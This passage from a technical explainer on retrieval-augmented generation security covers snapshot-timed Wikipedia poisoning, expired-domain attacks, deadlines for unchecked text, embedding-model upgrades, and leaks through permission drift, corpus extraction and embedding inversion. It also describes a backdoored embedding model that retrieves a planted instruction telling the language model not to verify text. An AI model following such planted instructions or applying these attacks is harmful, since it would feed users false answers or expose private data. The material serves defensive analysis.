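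Combining these figures, they conservatively estimated that an attacker could have got malicious text into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Rate limits and bans would stop anyone from editing on that scale, but an attacker who wants to change one answer about refunds may need only one page. For that attacker, a single timed edit has roughly a 6.5% chance of succeeding. This is far below the near-certainty in the company example because the predicted copying time was often off by longer than an edit survived. An edit made at a random time would have about a 0.7% chance, assuming that edits survive for 2.5 hours on average, the figure Carlini and colleagues use, and that snapshots appear twice a month.

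More recent figures suggest that survival times vary widely. Research notes on Wikimedia Phabricator give a median time to revert low-quality edits of 3 minutes on English Wikipedia, 2 hours on the Hindi edition and 1 to 2 hours on the Marathi edition. Bots reverted none of these edits in Hindi or Marathi. Another set of Phabricator notes, from work on elections, covers 142,538 edits between January and October 2024. Editors reverted 9.49% of them, with a median delay of 92 minutes, and a quarter of those reversions took more than 19 hours. Not all of these edits were malicious, but the delays show how long a disputed statement can remain available to a crawler. A company wiki may have nobody who patrols recent changes.

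Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy articles into its snapshot in random order over 24 hours, so an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place for up to a day. They calculated that this would protect about 90% of articles, provided the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit. If the invented company crawled at a random hour of the week, the outsider's 30-minute edit would again have a 0.3% chance of being crawled.

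The alternative is to copy the pages, hold the copy while trusted moderators revert bad edits, apply those reversions to it, and then release it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extending the time for review from 5 minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. A one-day hold would also delay honest updates by a day.

A team could delay only suspicious edits. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's data service for companies, supplies each article version with details of the editor's experience and a model's estimate of the probability that editors will revert it. In the sample record on its website, an account with more than 1,600 edits tried to simplify a table cell in the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics. The model estimates a 72% chance of reversion, so a strict threshold would also delay edits that look routine.

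### Pages that change after approval

An attacker who permanently controls a page doesn't need to time the attack. Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. The images can change after the dataset's makers have checked them, and if a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve something else at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million, by spending at most $60 a year on domains. They bought a few such domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

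A retrieval system has the same gap if a team approves a supplier's website once and the crawler returns every week. The approval covers the site's content on the day of the review, but the crawler copies whatever is there at each visit. Carlini and colleagues recommend storing a cryptographic hash of each item (a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes at all) and discarding downloads that don't match.

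Discarding every item whose hash has changed also removes a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the mismatches came from harmless changes such as resizing. For a retrieval index, discarding changed pages would defeat the purpose of recrawling them, but hashes are still useful for deciding which pages need another review.

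### Batches, prior checks and continuous updates

Faster updates remove an error sooner after someone corrects it at the source, but they leave less time to check new text before users can retrieve it.

| Design | Freshness | Exposure | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly batch | New text waits up to 7 days, 3.5 on average | A captured error can last 7 days after someone corrects the source | Continuous between updates |
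| Verification before visibility | New text waits for the check | None unless the check wrongly approves the text | Continuous after approval; wrongly refused text never appears |
| Continuous ingestion, checked afterwards or not at all | New text appears in seconds or minutes | Begins at once and lasts until a check or a correction removes the text | Immediate, but a later check can remove clean text |

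A team can combine these designs. The invented company could collect its changes all week and check them before the new index goes live. If a reviewer spent one minute on each of the 5,000 items, the work would take 83 hours, or about two working weeks for one person. An automatic check could process items as they arrive, one every two minutes on average. But if someone imported 1,000 pages at once and each check took a minute, the last page would wait almost 17 hours. The company would have to either hide new pages until they were checked or show them unchecked.

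### A deadline for unchecked text

*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which new text is retrievable at once, but the system hides it if a check hasn't approved it by a deadline. Text approved after the deadline becomes visible again as trusted text, so each item has at most one period of unchecked visibility.

The design records when several events happen to each item:

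| Time stamp | Event |
|---|---|
| $t_{\text{arrive}}$ | The item reaches the system |
| $t_{\text{visible}}$ | A search can first return it |
| $t_{\text{detect}}$ | A check finds it malicious |
| $t_{\text{contain}}$ | Searches stop returning it |
| $t_{\text{purge}}$ | The database physically deletes it |
| $t_{\text{audit}}$ | An audit takes place |

The freshness delay is $t_{\text{visible}} - t_{\text{arrive}}$. Unvetted exposure, $E_u$, is the time during which searches can return an item the check hasn't yet approved. Poisoning exposure, $E_p$, corresponds to the exposure window and runs from when a malicious item becomes visible until $t_{\text{contain}}$. Containment can come well before deletion, because the system can exclude an item from search results while its embedding is still in the database.

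If $T_p$ is the time allowed before the deadline and $\delta_{\text{hide}}$ is the enforcement delay, the time between the deadline and the moment searches stop returning the item, then

$$E_u \leq T_p + \delta_{\text{hide}}$$

The enforcement delay can be a large part of the total time that unchecked text stays visible. In one test on Milvus, an open-source vector database, hiding an item took up to about 0.43 seconds in 95% of cases under the weaker consistency settings, which let searches briefly read old data. With a one-second deadline, unchecked text could remain visible for about 1.43 seconds. Under the stricter settings, none of the completed searches returned an item after the system had hidden it.

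The deadline must also work when the checks fall behind. If the task that hides expired items shares a queue with the checks, it falls behind too. Xu, Zhou and colleagues avoided this with a separate scheduler. In a simulation with a 50-fold backlog, unchecked text stayed visible for about one deadline period with the separate scheduler and about 50 periods with a shared queue.

### What the deadline achieved

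The main test compared four policies on a laboratory version of a continuously updated index. It used 600 posts from 20 Newsgroups, an old collection of online discussions, and embedded them with a small open model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The researchers planted passages that repeated target questions and added assertive filler, then counted how often these passages appeared in the top five results. They ran five such workloads with the checks far behind and a one-second deadline.

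| Policy | Median poisoned retrievals (range) |
|---|---|
| Immediate visibility, no check | 49 (42–49) |
| Verification before visibility | 0 |
| Immediate visibility, later check, no deadline | 34 (29–34) |
| Immediate visibility, later check, one-second deadline | 7 (6–7) |

The number of clean results that the planted passages pushed out fell by the same amount, from 34 to 7. When the checks kept up, the median was 3 poisoned retrievals with or without the deadline.

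The fivefold reduction follows largely from the timing the researchers chose. Without a deadline, the planted passages stayed visible for about 4.7 seconds, and the deadline cut this to about one second. A 0.15-second deadline resulted in 1 poisoned retrieval, a 0.3-second deadline in 3, and a two-second deadline in 14. A longer backlog would make the reduction look larger. While a planted passage was visible, it displaced as many clean results as it did without a deadline, because the deadline doesn't change the ranking.

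Clean text also disappeared if it wasn't checked by the deadline. New items became visible within 3 milliseconds, but when checks were backlogged, all six new clean items in each workload expired unchecked. Five of the six returned before the test ended, after a median gap of 5.3 seconds. A customer could therefore see a new refund rule in one answer but not in the next.

When the system verified items before making them visible, clean items first appeared after 6.3 seconds and then stayed visible. Under the deadline policy, a typical item was visible for one second, hidden for 5.3 seconds, and then visible again from about 6.3 seconds onward. The policy therefore gave the backlogged system one second of early access to each clean item, but it also led to seven poisoned retrievals. That is a poor trade for a support assistant, since a new refund rule can usually wait a few seconds. Early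 access may be worth more for information that loses its value within seconds.

The planted passages sometimes affected questions the attacker hadn't targeted. They reached the top five for 75 to 88% of the target questions and 12 to 38% of other questions on the same topic, but for none of 40 unrelated questions. A passage aimed at one question about refunds might also appear for other refund questions, but a monitor that sampled only questions about unrelated products would miss it.

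These results come from a small test that lasted seconds and covered only retrieval, so they don't show how many answers would have changed. The test didn't cover replicated databases or caches, and a cached answer could outlast the deadline. The enforcement delay figures come from a single run on one machine. A repeat on another machine met the researchers' stability requirements in only two of five runs, and they drew no timing estimate from it. The bound doesn't depend on corpus size, but a company with a larger system would have to measure its own enforcement delay.

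### When the check approves a bad item

In the comparison of policies, the check was always right because the researchers supplied the correct decision for every item. A real check can approve a planted passage, and the deadline then no longer applies to it. If the check approves the passage after half a second, its unvetted exposure ends well within the bound, but its poisoning exposure continues until someone finds it. Verification before visibility fails in the same way.

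The researchers measured the effect of wrong approvals by making the check approve some planted passages on purpose. The median number of poisoned retrievals was 7 with no wrong approvals, 9 with one, 13 with two and 15 with three. These totals cover only a short observation period.

They also built a detector that looked for repetition within a passage and measured how close the passage was to existing posts from other sources. They set its threshold on one group of posts and tested it on another, with these results:

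| Test items | Correct decisions | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Planted passages of the kind it was designed for | 125 of 128 caught | 3 approved |
| Planted passages with natural-looking text added | 4 of 64 caught | 60 approved |
| Clean posts | 255 of 320 approved | 65 refused |

When the attacker wrote the passages differently, the detection rate fell from 98% to 6%. The detector also rejected 20% of clean posts. At that rate, the invented company would lose about 1,000 of its 5,000 new or changed items each week unless employees reviewed the rejected items.

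Simple rules based on word overlap can have a similar drawback. Sung, Zhou and colleagues tested a rule that drops retrieved documents containing too many of the question's words (*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, 2026). On two collections of scientific and medical texts, a threshold of 95% removed every planted document that repeated the whole question. The researchers caution that the rule closely fitted this attack, and that such filters can sharply reduce the retrieval of clean documents.

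Xu, Zhou and colleagues then applied their detector's decisions to the index. The detector wrongly approved 38 planted passages among 300 new items, and all 38 were still visible at the end of the test under every policy that used the detector. The company would have to find such passages later and remove them by source, batch or item. A weekly crawl wouldn't remove them if the attacker still controlled the source page, because each crawl would copy the same text again.

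## What changes when embeddings are regenerated?

When the hypothetical company changes its embedding model, it has to recompute all 200,000 embeddings. This can remove some kinds of poisoned data, but it can also leave the index only partly converted for weeks. Every later search then depends on the new model, which the company may have downloaded from a publisher it doesn't know.

### Why vectors from two models don't mix

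An embedding model learns to place related texts close together, but nothing in that task fixes which direction stands for which meaning. If the same rotation $R$ turned every embedding, all the dot products would stay the same:

$$(Rq) \cdot (Rd) = q \cdot d$$

Two models can rank documents identically while using different coordinates. The different coordinates cause problems when a system compares a question embedded by one model with a chunk embedded by the other.

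Suppose the old model gives a refund question the embedding (1, 0), the refund procedure (0.8, 0.6) and the office opening hours (0.28, 0.96). The new model rotates each embedding 90 degrees anticlockwise, so the question becomes (0, 1), the procedure (−0.6, 0.8) and the opening hours (−0.96, 0.28). All these embeddings have length 1, so their dot products equal their cosine similarities.

| Model for the question | Model for the procedure | Model for the opening hours | Similarity of the procedure | Similarity of the opening hours | Ranked first |
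|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 0.80 | 0.28 | Procedure |
| New | New | New | 0.80 | 0.28 | Procedure |
| New | Old | Old | 0.60 | 0.96 | Opening hours |
| New | New | Old | 0.80 | 0.96 | Opening hours |
| New | Old | New | 0.60 | 0.28 | Procedure |

With one model throughout, the procedure wins easily. In a half-converted index, the result depends on which chunk the system happened to convert first.

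Real embedding models differ by more than a rotation, even when they are versions of the same model. Li and colleagues, who devised the black-hole attack, embedded the same questions with two versions of BGE and searched documents embedded by the newer version. The two top-ten lists shared only 48 to 64% of their results. With two versions of GTE, whose architecture had changed between versions, the lists shared no results.

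### How an index comes to hold both

The simplest way to create a mixed-version index is to change the model setting without re-embedding the existing chunks. Each weekly update then embeds 5,000 chunks with the new model, so after four weeks at most 20,000 of the 200,000 have new embeddings. Questions also go through the new model, so the system compares them properly with at most a tenth of the index and more or less arbitrarily with the rest. A re-embedding job that stops partway has the same effect. If the two models produce embeddings of different lengths, the database will normally reject the new ones and someone will notice, but no error appears if the lengths match.

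An index that mixes old and new embeddings can favour the most recently added documents. Suppose a customer opens a ticket containing a false refund rule during the four weeks of re-embedding. The new model embeds the ticket, while the correct wiki page still has its old embedding and may not be retrieved for refund questions. The language model could then receive the false rule without the correct one, even if nobody had tuned the ticket to rank highly.

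A change in chunking or text cleaning is usually milder, because the same model embeds the old and new chunks and their vectors remain comparable. But if the company doubles its chunk size and reprocesses only edited pages, long chunks from those pages compete with short chunks from the others. New boundaries can also rejoin text that the old ones split. Nie and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG mostly failed in a pipeline with short chunks and reranking, so a planted passage that had no effect under the old settings might start to work under the new ones.

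### Rebuilding, running two indexes or translating

In a full rebuild, the company embeds the whole corpus with the new model in a second index, tests it, and then switches the index and the model that embeds questions together, so users never search a mixture of old and new embeddings. Li and colleagues call frequent re-embedding prohibitively expensive, but the cost depends on the size of the collection. Embedding 138 million documents took them more than 10 hours on eight high-end GPUs, and they estimated that doing it through OpenAI's paid API would cost $166 or $1,079, depending on the model. At the same rates, 200,000 chunks of 800 tokens would cost about $3 or $21. Testing the new index would cost the invented company more than embedding the chunks.

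The company can also keep the old and new indexes running for a while, send each question to both and merge the results. Each index then receives questions embedded by the model that built it, but the two sets of scores aren't on a common scale, so merging by raw score can favour one index even when its passages are no more relevant. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) estimates that running both indexes doubles the resources needed to serve users. A poisoned passage also has to be deleted from both indexes, since deleting it from the new one leaves it retrievable from the old one.

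A learned mapping leaves the old index in place and translates each question instead. Drift-Adapter, published in September 2025, embeds the question with the new model and applies a small function $g$ that approximates the old model's embedding:

$$g(f_{\text{new}}(q)) \approx f_{\text{old}}(q)$$

To learn $g$, Vejendla embedded 20,000 documents with both models and minimized the average squared distance between the translated embeddings and the old ones. The simplest version of $g$ is a rotation, which would exactly undo the change in the two-dimensional example. A second version is a linear map with a shift, and the most flexible is a small neural network.

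Vejendla tested upgrades from the text model MiniLM to MPNet, and from a smaller to a larger version of CLIP, a model that embeds images. According to the paper, each laboratory index held a million items. The table shows top-ten recall as a share of the recall from full re-embedding.

| Corpus | No mapping | Rotation | Linear map | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news articles) | 65.2% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
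| DBpedia-14 (encyclopedia entries) | 58.9% | 96.8% | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| Emotion (short messages) | 72.3% | 95.3% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| LAION-400M (images) | 63.5% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 97.8% |

The paper summarizes this as recovering 95 to 99% of the recall. The figures measure agreement with the new model's nearest neighbours, which may not be the documents a person would find relevant. When the old model was GloVe, a much simpler method that averages word vectors, the neural network recovered only 71.5%. Vejendla didn't test final answers, live traffic, billion-item indexes or several mappings in a row, and the paper doesn't cover poisoned passages.

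The paper estimates in one table that re-embedding a million texts takes about 100 GPU-hours, but in another it gives 0.5 to 1 GPU-hours. Much of its claimed hundredfold saving depends on the higher figure. The paper also doesn't explain how it drew a million items from AG News, whose standard training set has only 120,000 articles.

A later test, reported in *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), was much less favourable. It used collections of web passages and program code in which each question has known relevant results. The rotation recovered between 6% and 98% of the new model's recall, with a median of 60%. In an upgrade from MiniLM to the larger bge-base, the old model placed 83% of the relevant passages in its top ten and the new model placed 88%, but the new model with the rotation placed only 41%, so keeping the old model would have been far better. The study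 tried five types of mapping on 15 pairs of models. A mapping beat the old model in only one pair, which consisted of two closely related models, and it did so by less than half a percentage point.

Zhao and colleagues got better results when the old index picked 50 candidates for each question and the new model rescored them, embedding each candidate the first time it came up. In the same MiniLM upgrade, recall was within about 0.2 percentage points of the new model's. Embedding 50 candidates during a search took 31 to 187 milliseconds, and the company would still have to embed the rest of the corpus before it could retire the old index. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026) describes a method for a later step, which reuses links from the old HNSW graph to build the new one once the new embeddings exist.

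Vejendla and Zhao et al. both simulated upgrades on public datasets. Neither studied a company's live re-embedding run, so their results don't show how often real indexes end up mixed or how long they stay that way.

### Which poison survives

A learned mapping probably preserves the poison. The planted embeddings stay in the index, and the mapping is trained to approximate the old question embeddings, so a passage tuned for the old model should keep much of its advantage. Full re-embedding recomputes each embedding from its text, and whether a planted passage keeps its advantage then depends on how the attacker got it retrieved.

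Li and colleagues argue that re-embedding removes the vectors planted in a black-hole attack, though they didn't test this. They don't discuss the text that the attacker attached to those vectors. Re-embedding every stored record would give that text an ordinary embedding, so the text, along with any phishing link in it, can still come up for questions it resembles. An attacker who still has write access could also compute new vectors for the new model.

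Poisoned text tuned word by word for one embedding model mostly stops working under another. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) tested this with seven retrievers in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, using the attack Zhong and colleagues introduced. They tuned 10 or 50 passages for each retriever, added them to the Natural Questions corpus and searched it with the other retrievers, which closely resembles re-embedding a poisoned corpus with a new model. Most attack success rates were 0.0%, and the rest were small.

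The same study suggests that such passages can be more dangerous before an upgrade than Zhong and colleagues reported. A single planted passage reached the top 20 for 48% of questions against the fine-tuned version of Contriever, compared with 0.5% in their paper. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas suspect a typing error in the earlier paper.

Other ways of tuning text may carry over better to a new embedding model. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes its attack as transferable. The attack's passages are still nonsense, but they follow the patterns of natural text more closely than those from earlier attacks.

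A fluent false statement about refunds doesn't need to transfer in this sense, because any competent embedding model will place text about refunds near questions about refunds. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG relies on this. A better model may rank the false statement higher than the old model did. Last year's refund terms would survive re-embedding for the same reason.

Re-embedding is a poor way to clean an index. It works best against nonsense text, which is also the easiest for a reader to recognize, and it leaves believable lies retrievable. The nonsense also stays in the corpus and can become retrievable again if the company goes back to the old embedding model.

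### Fitting thresholds again

Many detectors flag a chunk when some measurement of its embedding passes a threshold, but the right threshold depends on the model that produced the embedding. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas compared the lengths of embeddings from clean and planted passages. With Contriever, the clean embeddings had a length of about 1.69 and the planted ones 8.51. With Dragon+, a more robust retriever, the lengths were 65.65 and 70.87.

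They didn't test a detector, but the figures show what could go wrong. A team using Contriever might flag every embedding longer than 5. After a switch to Dragon+, this rule would flag almost every clean chunk. A threshold of about 68 would suit the new scale, but the detector would probably still be less accurate, because planted embeddings were five times as long as clean ones under Contriever and only 8% longer under Dragon+. If the new system scales every embedding to length 1, length can no longer distinguish planted embeddings from clean ones. Similarity thresholds for spotting duplicates or reusing cached answers also need to be rechecked, since a similarity of 0.9 can be rare under one model and common under another.

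To refit a threshold, the team can review a sample of chunks, embed the clean ones with the new model, and choose the value that gives a tolerable false-positive rate. Without the review, any poison in the sample would count as normal. At a 1% false-positive rate, the invented company would have about 50 false alarms among its 5,000 weekly items. The team should then test the threshold on known planted passages, because it may miss more of them than the old one did at the same false-positive rate.

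### When the embedding model is the attack

An upgrade can bring in an embedding model that someone has tampered with. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) showed how this could work in a laboratory pipeline. Common instructions to check retrieved text had weakened earlier poisoning attacks. The researchers therefore altered an embedding model so that chosen questions would also retrieve a planted instruction telling the language model not to check.

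The alteration has to be narrow, or ordinary searches would change and someone would notice. Dai and colleagues trained a second network to compute a small change to the embedding model's weights:

$$\Delta W = UV^{\top}$$

$U$ and $V$ are thin matrices, which limits how much the change can do. Training rewarded changes that made the chosen questions retrieve the instruction and penalized any effect on unrelated text.

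The altered model retrieved the planted instruction for every targeted question. With GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 94% of the time, 46 percentage points more than PoisonedRAG. With the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and QwQ, it succeeded at least 93% of the time. The altered model's performance on BEIR, a standard set of retrieval benchmarks, differed from the original's by less than 1%, so a team that chose a model by its benchmark scores would have no reason to reject it.

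The attacker needs more access than someone who can only open a support ticket. The company has to adopt the altered model, for example by downloading it from a public platform such as Hugging Face, and the corpus has to contain the instruction and the false passages. At the invented company, the attacker might be able to plant that text through a support ticket, but would still have to know or guess which model the company was going to use.

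Dai and colleagues compared DisarmRAG with TrojanRAG, an earlier attack through the retriever, and report that DisarmRAG was more effective and harder to detect. Li and colleagues describe a related family of attacks in which someone poisons an embedding model's training data so that any text containing a rare trigger word gets an embedding close to one the attacker chose. These attacks require influence over the model's training or fine-tuning.

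Before adopting a model, a team can check where it came from. Downloading the model from its original developer and recording a cryptographic hash of the file guards against a later swap, although the hash can't show that the developer was honest. If a third party offers a copy of a well-known model, the team can check that its weights match the original release. This doesn't help with a model that the third party has legitimately fine-tuned, because its weights should differ.

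The team can also run the same questions through the old and new embedding models on the same corpus and read the chunks that only the new model retrieves. If an attacker has targeted 10 of the 10,000 questions that customers ask, a random sample of 200 has only about an 18% chance of including any of them. The team would do better to start with the questions where a false answer would do the most harm, such as those about refunds, payments and account recovery, and to look for retrieved chunks that contain instructions for the language model.

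## How does sensitive content get into an index, and does deletion remove it?

Sensitive content usually enters an index because the system copies everything from a source where it was stored for good reason. The copy can then reach people who couldn't open the original, and it can remain in the index after someone deletes the original.

### Routes into the index

The invented company's connector reads the wiki through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. If that account can open every page, the connector also copies salary tables and complaints about named employees into the index. The search can still filter out items that a user isn't allowed to open, but if the filter fails, everything the connector copied is exposed. Limiting the connector to the support pages would keep the salary tables out of the index, so a filter failure couldn't expose them.

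The filter relies on the access list that the connector copied with each item, and an incremental refresh like Microsoft's misses later changes to that list. If a manager restricts a wiki page at 9:00 and the next full refresh runs at midnight, former readers lose access to the page immediately, but the assistant can quote it to them for another 15 hours. This mismatch between the source's permissions and the index's copy is known as permission drift, and with weekly full refreshes it could last seven days.

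Later copies of a page's content can lose its access list altogether. If the assistant answers a manager's question from a restricted page and stores the answer in a shared cache, it may later give that answer to an employee whose own search would have returned nothing. The company can avoid this by reusing a cached answer only for people with the same permissions.

Customers write their addresses in support tickets, and sometimes a medical reason for wanting a refund. The ticket system shows each ticket only to its author and to support agents. But if the assistant searches the index through its own account, it answers every customer's question with a support agent's access. Even an up-to-date access list doesn't prevent this, because it lists what the assistant may read, not what the customer may read. The company would have to pass the customer's identity to the search, keep tickets out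 of the customer-facing index, or remove personal details before embedding the text. If it removes an address from the stored text later, the old embedding still reflects the address until the system computes a new one.

### Private again, but still in the cache

On February 26, 2025, Lasso (2025), a company that sells security tools for generative AI, reported that Microsoft's deployed chatbot Copilot could return content from one of Lasso's own GitHub repositories (code projects), although GitHub itself showed "page not found". Lasso's co-founder Ophir Dror told TechCrunch that the repository had briefly been made public by mistake, and that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had indexed and cached it. The blog post *Private GitHub Data Lingers in Copilot Training* (2025) quotes the TechCrunch article. Despite the post's title, Dror's explanation concerns a search cache, not model training.

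Lasso then listed repositories that had been public at any time in 2024 and searched Bing's cache for those since deleted or made private. According to a copy of its research post in the AI Incident Database, Lasso extracted 20,580 repositories, affecting 16,290 organizations, and found more than 300 tokens, keys and other secrets. It also found over 100 internal software packages that might be vulnerable to dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package under an internal package's name so that the company's tools install it instead.

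Lasso told Microsoft about the exposed repositories in November 2024, and Microsoft restricted public access to Bing's cache in January 2025. Microsoft called the caching behaviour "acceptable", according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot*. Dror warned that Copilot and similar tools might still hold data that ordinary web searches no longer showed.

The case shows that an index can keep serving a page after its owner withdraws it, but the totals need careful reading. They count what Lasso extracted through Bing's cache, not what Copilot quoted to users. Every repository had once been public, so anyone could have copied it then. Lasso also sells protection against this kind of exposure.

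Crawlers often miss pages that are public only briefly. A weekly crawler has a 29% chance of catching a page that is public for 48 of the week's 168 hours. After any such mistake, the owner should still replace any exposed keys, which makes remaining copies of the old ones useless. Personal details such as a customer's home address or diagnosis are harder to replace.

### Leaks that require different access

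Once sensitive text is in the index, it can get out in several ways, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

| Leak | What the person needs | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant quotes a chunk to the wrong user | One ordinary question | Correct, current permissions for the person asking |
| A user extracts the corpus by questioning | Many questions, and a model that repeats what it retrieves | Permissions, and limits on questions and returned chunks |
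| Someone reconstructs text from its embedding | A copy of the embedding, and usually access to the embedding model | Control of storage and old copies |

A person can also learn something without seeing any stored text. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular document is in the corpus. Arzanipour and colleagues define it as a game. A fair coin decides whether a document $d^*$ comes from inside or outside the corpus, and the attacker sees the document, a question $q$ and the system's answer $y$, then guesses the result $b$. The system protects membership if no attacker does noticeably better than chance:

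$$\left|\Pr[\mathcal{A}(q, y, d^*) = b] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \leq \delta$$

For example, questions to a medical assistant might reveal that a named patient's record is in its corpus, even if the assistant never quotes the record.

The remedy they describe is differential privacy, which limits how much any one document can affect the output. The retriever adds random noise to each document's similarity score before it picks the top k. The average size of the noise is $1/\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the average noise is 1, which is larger than the 0.76 gap between the refund procedure and the office opening hours in the earlier three-chunk example, so the search would often return the wrong chunk. At $\varepsilon = 100$, the average noise falls to 0.01 and the ranking mostly stays the same. But the guarantee then allows one document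 to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to $e^{100}$, which is no practical protection. A company would therefore struggle to get both useful answers and a meaningful guarantee from this method.

### Extracting the corpus by questioning

Zeng and colleagues described corpus extraction in 2024 in *The Good and the Bad*, an early study of privacy in RAG. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) defines the attacker's aim as obtaining as many different documents as possible. Each question must make the retriever return documents the attacker doesn't have yet and make the language model repeat them word for word. According to the paper, the attack is practical without prior knowledge of the language model or the documents.

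The number of chunks per question sets a minimum on the work. To obtain a share $r$ of a corpus of $|\mathcal{D}|$ chunks, the attacker needs at least

$$N \geq \frac{r\,|\mathcal{D}|}{k}$$

questions. For half of the invented company's 200,000 chunks, that is 5,000 questions if the assistant retrieves 20 chunks at a time and 20,000 if it retrieves five. Real attacks need more, because different questions often return the same chunks. On the other hand, half of the chunks may be enough. With OpenAI's default settings, each chunk shares half its text with the next one, so every other chunk of a long document contains nearly all of it.

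Recent attacks mainly try to reduce the repetition. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, May 2026) reports that existing attacks typically extracted little data and had limited practical effect. Its attack varies the questions and estimates which topics the corpus covers. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun and Küpçü, 2026) pushes each new question away from parts of the embedding space that earlier questions have covered. It reports extracting half of a corpus with up to 6.77 times fewer questions than existing attacks. Against systems with active defences, it reports extraction rates of 50.7 to 96.3%, and its attack was the most effective on four of five defended targets.

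Researchers who propose a new attack have a reason to stress the weakness of older ones, and the factor of 6.77 is a best case. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that the older, weaker results still describe the risk.

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes defences that limit how many documents the retriever returns or how loosely related to the question they may be. Returning five documents instead of 20 quadruples the minimum number of questions needed to extract the collection, but it also gives honest users less context and makes that context easier to poison. Filtering by the user's permissions before retrieval limits the loss more firmly, because no question can then return a chunk that the user may not read. Extraction remains a problem when a company lets users ask about a collection but doesn't want them to have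 a copy of it.

### How an embedding becomes text again

Embedding inversion reconstructs a text from its embedding, so embeddings can expose sensitive content, although companies sometimes treat them as anonymous because they are only lists of numbers. Someone who steals a complete index hardly needs inversion, because most systems store each chunk's text beside its embedding. Inversion matters when the embeddings are stored without the text, which happens when a company keeps its documents in-house but stores the embeddings with an outside provider, or when it deletes the text but not the embedding.

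Vec2text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues introduced in 2023, works by repeated correction. One trained network makes a first guess at the text. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model $\phi$ and compares the result with the stolen embedding $e$. A second network, the corrector $C$, uses the difference to write a better guess:

$$x^{(t+1)} = C\left(e,\; \phi(x^{(t)}),\; e - \phi(x^{(t)}),\; x^{(t)}\right)$$

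*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) says that vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings in its strongest reported setting. Vec2text has to be trained again for each embedding model. This takes 5 million pairs of texts and embeddings and two days on four GPUs, according to *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025).

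Their own method, ZSinvert, avoids that training. It searches for the text whose embedding is most similar to the stolen one:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

A language model proposes likely next words, and the search keeps the 30 partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the target. It then repeats the search for sentences similar to the best result. Finally, a correction model, which works for any embedding model and takes ten minutes to train, combines the candidates into one text. On 32-token web passages, the reconstructions scored 50 to 60 out of 100 on F1, a measure of word overlap. Vec2text is more exact, but Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker may need to recover only one confidential fact.

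They also tested ZSinvert on emails from the energy company Enron. One reconstruction was garbled but still revealed that the recipient had been promoted to MD. GPT-4 judged that 82 to 92% of the reconstructions leaked something, depending on the embedding model. The bar was low, because GPT-4 was asked whether a reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original.

An attacker may have only a few examples of texts with their embeddings. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, first train a network on public data to turn embeddings from the attacker's own model into text. They then translate the stolen embeddings into that model's coordinates. If the rows of $E_V$ and $E_A$ are the embeddings of the same leaked texts under the victim's and the attacker's models, they choose the matrix $W$ that minimizes

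$$\lVert E_A - E_V W \rVert^2$$

Drift-Adapter uses this same kind of linear map to keep an old index working after a change of model. With 1,000 leaked pairs, the method had a ROUGE-L score of about 41 on two OpenAI embedding models. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, here on a scale from 0 to 100. With a single pair, the score was about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors, so one pair gives an attacker very little, though Chen and colleagues call that result a partial success.

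*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) surveys methods for reconstructing text and finds that all of them require either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked pairs. Zero2Text (2026) needs no leaked pairs but still queries the model. The need for model access gives little protection to a company that uses a commercial embedding service, because an attacker can open an account too. A private, specially trained model would make the attack harder.

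### Commercial models in 2026

In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes published a laboratory test of vec2text on two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and the older open model GTR-base. They used 800 texts of each type, each 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed up to five corrections. The table shows the share of texts they recovered exactly, ignoring differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces.

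| Text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

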